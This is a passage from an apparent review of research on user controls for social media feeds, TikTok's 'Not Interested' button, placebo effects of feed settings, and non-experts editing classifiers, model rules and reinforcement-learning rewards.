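Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the differences. One is that "caring" is easier for a lay reader to grasp than "self-directed actions". The other is that X's own order may already favor certain values, so ranking by them changes the feed less. Ranking by pleasure, which is already strong in ordinary X feeds, was fairly hard to spot.

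The second reason affects what the test measures, because a dial can fail either when the setting had no visible effect or when the user's feed was already much like the one they asked for. Somebody who loves jokes and gets a feed full of them will struggle to say which version came from turning up pleasure, even though the feed may already suit them well.

### When people choose their own settings

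For the second experiment, the researchers recruited another 250 people and randomly assigned each to a group that could move one, two, three, four, five or all nineteen sliders. Everyone could see all nineteen. The feed re-sorted as they moved a slider, so they could compare settings. They then judged four pairs of feeds as before, but with new posts, so they couldn't succeed just by remembering what had been at the top.

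The drop from 72.6% to 61.5% correct calls for some caution. The researchers had planned to test whether accuracy falls steadily as a person moves more sliders, and they found a slight downward trend that could easily be chance (p = 0.14). They compared one slider with more than one (p = 0.02) in an exploratory analysis, after seeing the results. Splits chosen this way produce false alarms more often than their p-values suggest.

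Two findings still suggest that the drop is real. An earlier pilot with 150 people also showed a large fall after the first slider, followed by a plateau. The difference also remained when the researchers compared people by how many sliders they were allowed to move (p = 0.03). This matters because that limit was assigned at random, while people who choose to move many sliders might differ from the others.

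The settings had a large effect on the feed. The order of posts in the re-ranked feeds had an average correlation of 0.06 with X's order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When two orders of 210 posts are unrelated, their top twenties share about two posts on average, so participants were typically comparing two almost entirely different sets of posts. Even so, people who had moved several sliders truly recognized their own feed in only about a quarter of comparisons.

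The researchers attribute this to mental effort, because it is harder to keep several values in mind while reading forty posts. Another of their experiments suggests an additional cause. They repeated the test with 69 new people, but replaced X's feed with a random shuffle of the same posts. People with one slider were right 71.1% of the time, and people with all nineteen were right 69.4% of the time, up from 61.0% for the group with all nineteen in the original test.

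If effort alone explained the result, people should have found the shuffled feed just as hard to tell apart. The researchers think X's order may already reflect users' values slightly, which would make it harder to tell apart than a random order. A feed built from many sliders might also resemble X's mix of topics more than a feed of only caring posts does. With only 37 people in the nineteen-slider group, the improvement may partly be luck.

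In both versions of the test, participants may have relied on a simpler cue to identify their re-ranked feed. Re-ranking raises posts that express values of any kind, so a participant could correctly pick the more earnest of the two feeds without noticing the effect of their own settings. A further test could ask participants to distinguish a feed ranked by their own settings from one ranked by a stranger's. If they could, that would show that the sliders capture something specific to the person who set them.

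### What a correlation of 0.39 can show

The slider experiment offers some evidence on this by comparing people's settings with their survey answers. For the 47 people who could move every slider, the average correlation was 0.39, which means that survey answers account for roughly 15% of the variation in the settings. An average this high would be very unlikely if people had moved the sliders at random. The correlation varied a great deal from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Only 38.3% of people had a correlation that was statistically significant on its own, but with just nineteen values per person, a correlation has to reach about 0.46 to be significant.

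The number could overstate how well sliders capture people's values, because participants answered the survey shortly before they saw the sliders. Someone who has just answered 57 questions about things like tradition, wealth and loyalty may set the sliders to match those answers, and might choose differently at another time.

It could also be too low, because people don't always want to see the values they hold in their feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked thirteen other people, recruited through university mailing lists, to think aloud while using the sliders. One of them cared about protecting nature but turned that slider down, expecting that people on X were "just going to amplify the worst part of it". Sensible choices like this lower the correlation between values and settings.

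Other participants used the sliders to find posts on particular topics. One wanted posts about AI and turned up achievement, which worked and also brought up a motivational speaker the person liked. Another wanted research on fairness in computer science and turned up responsibility and equality. We can't infer much about either person's moral priorities from these settings, because they had learned or guessed which posts each slider would bring up.

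A perfect correlation would therefore not be the ideal result. The figure shows that the settings carry some information about the person, but not how fully people managed to express what they wanted. To measure that, researchers would need to ask people what they wanted from the feed before they touched a slider, and then have them judge the posts they got. One participant said it was unclear how some of the values would translate into a re-ranked feed, which suggests that at least some of the missing agreement came from confusion.

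### How many dials can people use?

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) is a browser extension that re-ranks X by any of 78 values, far more than the nineteen sliders above. It uses the same kind of weighted sum as the X sliders, but scores each post only 0, 1 or 2 on each value and re-ranks about 70 posts at a time.

The researchers began with 145 values from six published lists, three from psychology and three from research on online communities and recommenders. They removed values that nobody could judge from a single post, such as diversity of content, which left 111. They then merged values whose scores had a correlation of 0.6 or more. This helps keep sliders from counting the same quality twice, although values that correlate at 0.5 still get separate sliders.

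In their experiment, 257 people had ten minutes to adjust their feeds. Forty-four could use the whole library, and the others got one of the six lists, which had between 6 and 32 values each. People with the whole library set 48.9% of the values on average, or about 38, and 31.8% of them set even the least popular value, "Committing". When people with a single list named a value they wanted but didn't have, the library had a counterpart in 65.5% of cases.

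So people are willing to set dozens of dials, but they may not learn what each one does. The group with the whole library re-ranked the feed 6.5 times on average, or about once for every six values they set. If six values have changed and the feed looks wrong, it is hard to tell which to undo. Still, one of the twelve people the researchers interviewed got a lot of political posts after the first attempt, worked out which values might be responsible, turned some down and saw a big difference.

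Ten of the twelve interviewees preferred the full library, and some said its extra values were more concrete. However, all twelve had started with a single list, so they had practice before using the library. Kolluri and colleagues did not test whether anyone could recognize the resulting feed without labels. Their evidence, like that of the early studies, is therefore about what people like and choose.

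The weight people gave a value depended heavily on which other values were available. The average weight on equality was 0.50 among people who had only the list containing it, and 0.07 among people who had the whole library. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the second group could be more precise and used values such as tolerance, broadmindedness and compassion instead. This is plausible, but the same numbers would appear if people had spread their attention over more sliders. The pattern also fits the older finding that people's weights depend on how the list is divided.

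The researchers acknowledge that the opening selection of values may also have influenced which ones people explored, at least in such a short experiment. New users of the full library saw five values before any others. One of these, "Knowledge, informativeness", became the most frequently used value, at 88.6%. Another, "Collectivism", tied with spam as the value people most often turned down.

People can set dozens of dials, but the evidence that they can see what a dial did is fairly good for one dial and much weaker for two or more. Yet some participants in the X experiment were frustrated that they could move only two sliders, or even five. Letting people pick one or two dials at a time from a large library might give them enough choice while keeping the effects visible, but neither experiment tried this. People may also find it easier to type a request that combines a value with a topic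 than to express it with dials.

### After the first session

People judged all of these settings within minutes of first using them, when a new control is still interesting. The X experiments took place in a single session, *Alexandria* users had ten minutes, and the Spotify users spent about half an hour on three versions of the recommender. Participants in the SetFusion experiment were more satisfied with the sliders, and more willing to recommend them, if they had used the plain list first, so some of the enthusiasm may come from the contrast.

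Nobody in these experiments had to keep using a setting in daily life, including when they were tired or during an election. Some people might go back to X's order after a week, which platforms could take as proof that users prefer engagement ranking. Others might forget that they had moved a slider and not notice if it narrowed what they saw.

A feed can also change while the user's settings stay the same. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raise the possibility that if people click more on the caring posts their slider brings up, the engagement ranking that supplies the posts will learn to select more of them. The same caring weight of 0.5 would then produce a much more caring feed in June than in May, and the user would have to turn the slider down to keep the feed as it was.

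## Do the controls on large platforms work, and who uses them?

Large platforms mostly let users choose topics and reject posts, and seldom offer sliders. The best outside test of one of these controls found that TikTok's "Not Interested" button clearly reduces posts on an unwanted topic while the user keeps pressing it. But users have trouble judging this because the feed changes constantly anyway, and they can't see what it would have shown without the setting. Many users also don't know which settings exist.

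### What users can ask for

Instagram launched a control called "Your Algorithm" in the United States on December 10, 2025, for Reels, the app's short videos, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). It extended the control to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June, Hutchinson reports. Instagram fills in the first list of topics from what the person has done in the app. The person can delete topics, add others and name some they want to see less of. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* reports that they can also tap a topic to see examples of the videos Instagram files under it. These examples give people some idea of what a setting will do before they choose it.

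The list covers little besides what a post is about. *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (Bell, 2026) notes that users can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* reports that Instagram returned an error message when the reporter tried to add "ads" to the list of things to see less of. Instagram accepted "sponsored content" and "AI", but the reporter suspected that "AI" would affect videos about AI rather than videos made with it.

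Meta's *User Control*, the company's list of settings as of March 2026, includes a chronological feed of followed accounts and a feed of chosen favorites. Users can also hide posts containing certain words, limit political or sensitive content, and snooze suggested posts for 30 days. Someone who wants to see more of their friends can switch to a different feed, but no listed setting lets them keep the ranked feed and make friends count twice as much in it.

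Threads, Meta's text-based network, introduced "Dear Algo" in February 2026 and followed it with "Your Algo" on June 16, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026). Meta describes "Dear Algo" and Instagram's control in the same words, as ways to name topics a person wants to see more or less of. That description includes no preference weight, so a user can ask for less politics but can't say how much less or what they would give up to get it.

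TikTok lets people refresh their feed, filter out keywords and mark videos as "Not Interested", and it asks new users which topics interest them. Yet the company has told users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app", which amounts to relying on revealed preferences.

Since June, Instagram has been working to make its control easier to reach. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, describes a version that opens when users drag the home screen down and another that would appear between Reels. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, warned that some of these ideas "might not work". Hutchinson adds that the ideas don't address some of users' biggest requests.

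MySky, a smaller service that provides a feed for the social network Bluesky, offers more, giving users some control over how it finds and ranks posts. It can draw on accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, topics they have engaged with before, and popular posts elsewhere. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains that the ranking also considers whether a post seems constructive. An angry post can still count as constructive if it helps people relate to each other across a disagreement. Ranking posts this way is closer to the value sliders researchers have tested on X than to a list of topics.

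### What happened when TikTok accounts rejected a topic

Engadget's reporter added "snowboarding" to the Instagram list, and soon the first clip in Reels carried that label but showed freestyle skiing. The software may have correctly selected a clip with the requested label, and the label itself was wrong. One clip is weak evidence, though, because it might have appeared without the request.

To find out what a control does, researchers need to know what the same person would have seen without it. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to do this on TikTok by copying one account's viewing history to several others. Software operated the accounts on simulated Android phones. The researchers recorded the messages in which the app reports what an account has watched, made them appear to come from a new account, and resent them to TikTok. In a test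 of the method, four copies received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than accounts with no history.

The experiment had three phases, each 200 videos long.

1. An account searched for a topic and watched the first 25 results. It then scrolled through its main feed, watching every video on the topic and skipping the rest within two seconds. A second account skipped everything, for comparison.
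2. The researchers made four copies of the first account. Two skipped every video. The other two watched the videos on the topic and then marked each one as "Not Interested".
3. One account in each pair carried on as before, while the other went back to watching the topic.

Kaplan and colleagues ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. A language model used each video's caption, hashtags and similar information to judge whether the video was on topic. It agreed with the majority of four human raters on about 94% to 96% of videos, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos.

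TikTok quickly began showing each account videos that matched its interest. In the first phase, 89 of the 200 videos shown to the cooking account were about cooking, compared with 17 for the account that skipped everything. The figures were 89 and 3 for sports betting, and 76 and 3 for fitness.

Before running the full second phase, the researchers tried different responses on copies of an account that had watched cooking videos.

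| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

The button therefore worked. Each account that used it saw only nine or ten cooking videos in 200, so about that many presses were enough. It worked even though these accounts had watched each video before rejecting it, and watching normally brings more of the same. When the two signals conflicted, TikTok's software gave more weight to the button than to the viewing.

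The remaining 4.75% was statistically indistinguishable from the share of cooking videos shown to accounts with no particular interest in cooking. The button seems to have removed the interest that TikTok had inferred, but left the cooking videos that everybody gets. That will suit someone who is a little bored with recipes. But a person recovering from an eating disorder might have expected "Not Interested" to remove all cooking videos, and about one in every 21 videos they see would still be about cooking.

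In the full experiment, the button reduced videos on the topic significantly more than skipping did in 10 of 15 runs. In the other five, the researchers found no clear difference. The last two columns of the table count the runs in which the topic came back in the third phase, meaning that the account that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin, which was still rejecting them.

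| Topic | Button reduced the topic more than skipping did | Topic came back after skipping | Topic came back after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. The unwanted content returned after the accounts had stopped using the button and started watching the topic again. No account used the button for a while and then simply scrolled past, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a topic returns by itself.

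Whether a relapse is a failure depends on the person. If someone tires of cooking videos in March and enjoys them again in June, a feed that adapts is useful. If someone who is trying to stop gambling watches a betting video in a weak moment, the same adaptation is harmful. Watch time looks identical in both cases, so TikTok could only tell them apart by keeping the rejection in force until the user withdraws it. The audit suggests that later behavior can sometimes outweigh a "Not Interested" click.

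The runs without a relapse are also less reassuring than they look. The threshold was so strict that a rise from 10 videos in 200 to 20 would not have counted as a relapse. An account can also only go back to watching a topic if the feed still contains some of it. Sports betting was rare to begin with, which may be one reason it came back less often.

Real people would probably get weaker results from the button than the test accounts, which rejected every video that the language model recognized as being on the topic and had no other interests. The researchers point out that a statistically significant change can still fall short of what users expect, so their findings don't contradict the many people who complain that the button does nothing. Users also have to find the button, which TikTok puts in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

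### Why satisfaction is poor evidence

Few users can copy their account to see what a control did, so they judge it by how the feed feels. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) used interviews and an online experiment to test how far this can mislead them. People were more satisfied with a feed when it came with controls, whether or not the controls worked. One control was a slider for how popular the posts should be, which in the placebo version put the posts in random order.

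People also tended to blame themselves when the feed surprised them, whether the controls worked or were random. A person who asks for popular posts and gets an obscure one may decide that they misunderstood the setting, or explain to themselves why the post fits. Broken controls are therefore hard to detect from the outside, because users who blame themselves have no reason to complain. A company that hears few complaints about a setting can't conclude that it works.

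The size of the placebo effect is less certain. In the 2018 experiment, the placebo slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, ran a larger version with 762 American adults and found a much smaller effect. Each participant spent 60 seconds with a feed of tweets on topics they had chosen, with a working popularity slider, a placebo slider or no slider. The largest difference in average satisfaction between any two groups was 0.13 points.

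Part of the reason is that only about 30% of the people with a slider used it. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if the entire 0.13 points came from those people, they would have gained only about 0.4 points each. In follow-up experiments with people's own Twitter feeds, most of those with a slider used it, but average satisfaction was about the same with the working slider as without one.

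Hsu and colleagues suggest that the older slider may have been useful by accident. Participants in 2018 saw ten posts at a time, so moving even a random slider gave them something new to read. In the newer experiments, people could scroll down for more. If this explanation is right, some of the original placebo effect was a real benefit, though a different one from the one described on the label.

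The newer study was also designed to find out why a placebo slider might please people. The researchers compared four explanations, each of which predicts a different pattern.

| Possible explanation | What it predicts | Result in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the slider to improve the feed | Those who use it feel more in control and are therefore more satisfied | Supported, but the effect was small |
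| People like having a control available | Those who have a slider are more satisfied even if they never touch it | Not supported |
| People like clicking on things | A button that only swaps the first two threads also raises satisfaction | Not supported |
| Random order brings up fresher posts | A shuffled feed is more satisfying even without a slider | Not supported |

The evidence for the first explanation is weaker than the evidence that the overall effect is small. The researchers assigned the sliders at random, but participants decided whether to use them. The analysis adjusted for some likely differences between those who did and those who didn't, such as how much control they feel they have over their lives, but it can't rule out others. The researchers also chose not to ask participants what they expected, because the question might have raised their expectations.

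Both studies suggest that satisfaction is a poor test of steering, though they disagree about how much controls affect it. In 2018, satisfaction rose even though the control did nothing. In the newer experiments, it hardly moved even when the control worked. A company that surveyed its users could therefore mistake a broken control for a working one, or scrap a working one because users seemed no happier. However, sixty seconds with a feed is a short test, and people may not care much about "popularity". A control over a topic that upsets them might affect satisfaction more.

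Platforms cite user satisfaction to defend ranking. In September 2026, Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Instagram's head, Mosseri, responded that in a chronological feed engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction scores drop sharply, because posts from brands and publishers take over. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, objects that lawmakers consider time spent on the platform harmful and want to reduce it, so they would welcome a fall in engagement.

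The objection doesn't rebut the satisfaction scores, which are a better reason for concern than lost viewing time. If people dislike a chronological feed, offering it as the only alternative is a poor form of control. But the scores measure how much people like one feed compared with another, not whether the ranked feed follows their instructions or whether some people would accept a duller feed to spend less time on it.

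### Who knows that the settings exist?

People can't use a control they don't know about or can't find. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) counted the settings that affect what people see on major sites, and found 120 on Facebook and 20 on Instagram. They then asked 75 people online whether each of 35 Facebook settings existed, of which 24 were real and 11 were made up.

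The average participant got 23 right. Someone who said that every setting existed would have got 24. With a correction for blanket answers like this, about half of the participants did no better than chance. Most doubted that Facebook let them control how it personalized ads, although it did. Many also believed in notification and news feed settings that didn't exist.

People who spent more time on Facebook, or who had managed social media for a job, were more confident in their answers but no more accurate. Age made no detectable difference either. This is evidence against the idea that heavy users will work out how to control their feeds.

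The researchers also asked 36 people to find six settings while thinking aloud. Every person whose session they could analyze looked in the wrong place at least once. Some looked for birthday notifications under "Events", for instance. Others stopped at the wrong setting. Ten people who were supposed to permanently delete their account chose temporary deactivation instead, and eight of them thought they had succeeded. One person declined to look for the ad setting, reasoning that the company wanted the money too much to offer one.

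Even when people found the right setting, they sometimes misunderstood it. Turning off personalized ads, or removing topics and advertisers from ad settings, doesn't reduce the number of ads people see, but eight of 35 participants thought it would. Users are unlikely to discover this mistake, since people don't usually count the ads in their feed.

### How many people use them?

People readily change settings that somebody shows them. The researchers guided 35 of the Facebook participants through their own accounts, and 33 changed at least one setting. More than half removed a topic from the list of interests that Facebook had inferred for advertisers, usually because it was wrong. So some people do want to correct a platform's guesses, which Instagram's topic list now allows.

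However, the participants were paid to look at every page on a guided tour, which isn't normal use, and changing one setting out of dozens is an easy threshold to meet. Their existing settings better reflect what they had done on their own. The table compares these settings with how often people used the popularity slider in the later Twitter experiments.

| Control | Where people found it | Share who had used it |
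|---|---|---|
| Unfollowing someone on Facebook | In the feed | 86% |
| Settings found only on Facebook's ad preferences page | Several menus deep | About 35% |
| Popularity slider, general public | Next to a feed they were trying out | 30% |
| Popularity slider, regular Twitter users | Next to their own feed | 63% of sessions |

These numbers come from different groups and are not directly comparable, but they suggest that convenience matters. People used the control shown on a post that annoyed them far more than the page they had to look for. They also seemed more willing to adjust a feed when it was their own. Both patterns support Instagram's decision to test quicker ways to reach its topic list.

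The design of a settings page may also affect whether people change anything. During the interviews, Facebook was replacing its notification page with a longer one. All 13 people who saw the old page changed something on it, compared with about 20% of those who saw the new one. The groups were small, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to them at random. The researchers suspect that people looked less carefully at each setting when the page had more settings.

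A changed setting isn't always a deliberate choice, either. One participant insisted that they never unfollowed people, then found several people on their unfollowed list. Another found their mother there and assumed it was a mistake. Users can also lose a setting they chose. In an earlier study that Hsu and colleagues cite, people who had switched Facebook to chronological order did not know that it later switched itself back. A platform that counts non-default settings will therefore include some accidental changes and miss people whose chosen settings were reversed.

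There is little evidence about the newest controls. Meta lists its settings without saying how many people use them. Social Media Today predicts that few people will use Instagram's topic list, and argues that such controls mainly reassure users by existing. It gives no figures, though the prediction fits the low use of Facebook's ad settings. In the main popularity-slider experiment, people who had a slider and ignored it were no more satisfied than people without one, which is evidence against the reassurance theory. In the follow-up with regular Twitter users, people who ignored the slider reported feeling more in control but were no more satisfied.

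MySky had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026, according to Tech and Social Cohesion. They all had to seek it out, so a sizable group wants a different kind of ranking. The figure doesn't measure how many of them change the settings after the first day. We also can't infer from it what the average Instagram user would do, since people who install an alternative feed on Bluesky are probably unusually interested in how feeds work.

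Usage figures from the large platforms would help, but low use could mean that people are happy with their feed, can't find the control, or tried it and gave up. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people often bypass the official settings and improvise, for example by scrolling quickly past posts they don't want. On TikTok, skipping unwanted videos roughly halved the share of cooking videos in the first test. But skipping has a weaker and less lasting effect than the button, and it only works for as long as the person has the discipline to keep skipping.

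## Can non-experts correct a learning system's features or rewards?

People without technical training can improve a learning system by editing the words or rules it relies on, mainly when it has learned from few examples. Setting rewards is harder, because a system that acts over many steps adds them up. Even among people trained in the field, more than half wrote rewards that failed in a simple game. People without training did reasonably well on smaller tasks where either nothing depended on chance or the software picked the numbers.

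A slider on a feed changes how much a quality counts, but the company has already chosen the qualities. Interactive machine learning, in which a person repeatedly corrects a model and sees the results, can also let people change which features the model uses. A feature is a piece of information, such as a word in an email or the age of a house.

### Editing the words behind a decision

The usual way to correct a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, is to label examples. If someone moves a colleague's message about hockey into the "sports" folder, the program has to infer whether the reason was the topic or the sender. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that lets people correct the reason directly. It looks like an email inbox and sorts messages about hockey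 and baseball into two folders. A panel lists every word the program uses, and each word has one bar per folder. A taller bar means the word is more typical of that folder. Users can add or remove words and drag the bars up or down.

The program gives each folder a score and picks the higher one:

folder's score = folder's share of all labeled messages × probability of each word in that folder, multiplied together

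probability of a word in a folder = (times it occurs there + extra) / (the same sum for all words)

The extra count starts at 1 for every word, so that a word missing from one folder doesn't reduce the whole score to zero. Dragging a word's bar up raises its extra count, as if the word had occurred more often.

Suppose the program uses ten words, which occur 40 times in total in each folder. Adding one extra per word makes the denominator 50. "Canadian" occurs three times in hockey messages and once in baseball messages, so its probabilities are 4/50 and 2/50, twice as high for hockey. If a user drags the hockey bar up until the extra is 7, the hockey probability becomes 10/56, about 4.5 times the baseball one. Two occurrences of the word in a message then favor hockey by about 20 to 1, up from 4 to 1.

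As a small side effect, the edit makes every other word about 11% less typical of hockey, because the bottom of the hockey fraction rose from 50 to 56. A word like "player", which was equally common in both folders, now counts slightly toward baseball, although the user never touched it.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible. It started with only ten labeled messages, and another 1,185 were unlabeled. Forty people had the word panel and explanations of each decision, while the other 37 could only label messages. The table uses F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only when a program finds most of the messages on a topic and rarely assigns other messages to that topic.

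| Average per person | Words and labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | – |
| Words removed | 8.2 | – |
| Bars adjusted | 18.3 | – |
| F1 with the program's short word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labeled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score on a test of understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People who could edit the words a program used produced a better program than people who could not, after labeling about a quarter as many messages. They removed 7.4 of the program's ten original words on average, and found the work no more demanding than the other group did.

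The result reversed when the researchers later retrained the programs on every word in the labeled messages, without the word edits. With 182 labels and a full vocabulary, the programs did better than anything people achieved with the panel, though this doesn't show that the edits did any harm. Editing words therefore makes most sense when examples are scarce, such as when a user has just created a folder. Someone with hundreds of labeled messages may not need it.

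The gap in understanding is also less clear than the scores suggest, because people who had used the word panel had a similar panel in front of them during the test and the others did not. The test asked why a program would put each of twelve short messages in a particular category. Most of the gap came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, where people who had used the panel scored 6.8 out of 8 and the others scored 2.8. People could read the panel correctly, but we don't know how much they would have remembered without it. Both groups did badly on the effect of folder size, scoring 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8. The people with the word panel had been shown an explanation of this effect, but folder size had no bar to drag, which may be why they ignored it.

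### Edits that work only on visible cases

People judge an edit by the examples in front of them, and an improvement there may not carry over to new ones. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, tested this with 25 people who had taken a machine learning course or built models. Each worked with a program trained on 400 film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They saw 56 words, one at a time, and decided whether the program should keep using each. The screen showed the program's F1 score with and without the word, measured on 100 other reviews. The researchers then tested the edited programs on 2,500 reviews not used in the editing.

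| Average F1 | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reviews behind the scores on the screen | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 new reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

The small drop on new reviews could be chance (p = 0.23), so the fairest conclusion is that the editing made no difference. The people doing the editing, however, would have seen what looked like a four-point gain.

The likely reason is that the scores on the screen were mostly noise. The program used about 6,460 words and phrases, so dropping one should barely change the score. Yet when the score was higher without a word, it was higher by 4.3 points on average. With only 100 reviews, a few changing category can produce a difference that large. Over 56 decisions, a user can accumulate many chance improvements on those 100 reviews that don't carry over to the next 2,500, a problem called overfitting.

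In a survey afterwards, participants rated their own sense of a word's tone as more important (4.24 out of 5) than the scores (1.96). But their common sense didn't help much, perhaps because the program had already learned obvious words such as "awful" from its 400 reviews.

Wu and colleagues also ran 97,200 simulations with different data, learning methods and editing habits. On average, edits made no difference. They tended to help when the program had 500 examples and to hurt when it had 5,000. This fits the results from EluciDebug, whose program started with ten examples. EluciDebug's users could also add words that the program wasn't using, while the film reviewers could only keep or remove words their program already used. Adding a word is more likely to give a program information that its examples don't contain.

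Someone who deletes a topic from their feed because of one annoying post is in a similar position to the film reviewers. They will see that the post has gone, but not which of the other removed posts they would have enjoyed.

### Rewriting a model's rules

A word list shows which inputs a model uses, but not how it combines them. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave people a flowchart of a model's rules to rewrite. In one task, the rules used a house's age, living area and number of bedrooms to predict whether its price was high or low. The other tasks were to predict income and heart disease. When a user changes the flowchart, the software builds the new rules into the underlying neural network.

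The researchers recruited 43 participants through a university mailing list. They trained the model on one part of the data and gave participants a guideline drawn from a different part, so participants started with information that conflicted with the model's. Fifteen people could only read the model's rules, fourteen could rewrite them, and the other fourteen could both rewrite them and ask the software to improve their thresholds or reorganize their rules.

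| Average result | Read only | Rewrite | Rewrite with software help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model correct on cases like those behind the guideline | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Model correct on cases like those it had learned from | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Participants predicted the model's decision with the rules in view | 62–77% | 88–93% | 88–94% |
| Editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

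On cases like those behind the guideline, the original model did no better than chance. Rewriting it raised its accuracy on those cases by 22 points but lowered it by 19 points on cases like those it had learned from. The differences in the first row are large, but the overall test for them was not statistically significant. Whether the rewriting counts as a correction depends on which kind of case the model will be used for. The researchers had given participants a good guideline for one kind, so anyone who copied it would do well on those cases. A user with a mistaken theory of heart disease could rewrite the model just as easily, and its predictions would then reflect that theory.

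People also don't always aim for accuracy. In a preliminary study of fourteen students, most preferred rules that made sense to them, even when the guideline was more accurate. One said, "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic".

The third row of the table shows a benefit, since users need to predict what a system will do. But the groups were predicting different models. The readers had to predict one that disagreed with what they had just learned, while the others were predicting the results of rules they had written themselves. One of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it." This is a good reason to let people write rules, but it doesn't mean that editing taught them how the original model worked.

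Like the word panel, the rules saved effort. On the heart disease task, Chen and colleagues calculated that a person would have to label 148 cases, taking about 16 minutes, to match what people achieved in 3.4 minutes of rewriting with software help. This is an estimate, because they simulated the labeling with the guideline itself instead of having people do it.

### Why rewards that add up defeat intuition

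A classifier sorts each message separately, so a badly chosen number puts some messages in the wrong folder, and the user may notice. A reinforcement learning agent takes many steps and is trained to maximize its total reward. That total depends on the size of each reward and on how long the agent can keep collecting it, and people tend to overlook the duration.

Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, to write rewards for a game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and each round lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while it is thirsty. On every step there is a 10% chance that it becomes thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water and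 drink. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst, and one of them chose these:

| State of the agent | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1.0 |

The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the rewards look sensible. The best state gets the most, the worst gets the least, and being hungry gets more than being thirsty because a thirsty agent can't eat. An agent that stays at the water and avoids thirst earns 0.3 a step, or close to 60 points over 200 steps, but it scores nothing in the actual game because it never eats.

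A reward of 0.3 per step beats the 1.0 available at the food because of the walk back. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance in the smaller of the researchers' two grids.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Compared with staying at the water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry only | 9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Eat until thirst returns | About 10 | 1.0 | +7.0 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −11.7 |

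The agent scores 4.7 points less by making the trip than by staying where it was. And this is a lucky trip, since the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is only 39%. On the other trips, the agent has to turn back before it has eaten anything.

The participant's rewards failed because of the size of the gaps between them, given how long the agent spends in each state. The order of preference wasn't the problem. Rewards of −0.01, 0.01, 0 and 1 put the four states in the same order, and with them the agent would go and eat, because staying at the water would earn 2 points in a whole round while one successful trip would earn about 10. Giving hunger a positive number wasn't a mistake in itself either. Subtracting 0.3 from all four rewards would make waiting worth nothing, but it would also lower the total for every possible behavior by the same 60 points, so the agent would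 still stay at the water.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted rewards that failed to encode the task, meaning that in at least one layout the best policy under their rewards was not the best way to play. When Booth and colleagues placed the food and water as close together as the game allows, 83% of the submitted rewards worked, compared with 47% when the two were as far apart as possible.

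Participants thought aloud, and 83% of them reasoned by ranking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate, and noticing this did not always prevent mistakes. One participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. That participant's rewards were −0.05, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, which failed for this reason when the food was far away.

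Each time someone trained a new agent, the game moved the food and water to one of twelve possible layouts. Participants tried about four different sets of rewards on average, so some of them probably never saw a layout in which their rewards failed. Like the people who edited words based on 100 film reviews, they were judging from a limited sample.

Participants could have avoided most of this trouble with a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and 0 otherwise. That reward matches the aim exactly, and all the available learning methods could work with it. Yet 97% of participants added rewards for other things, a common practice meant to help an agent learn faster. An ordinary user would probably be tempted to do the same and reward each sign of progress as well as the result.

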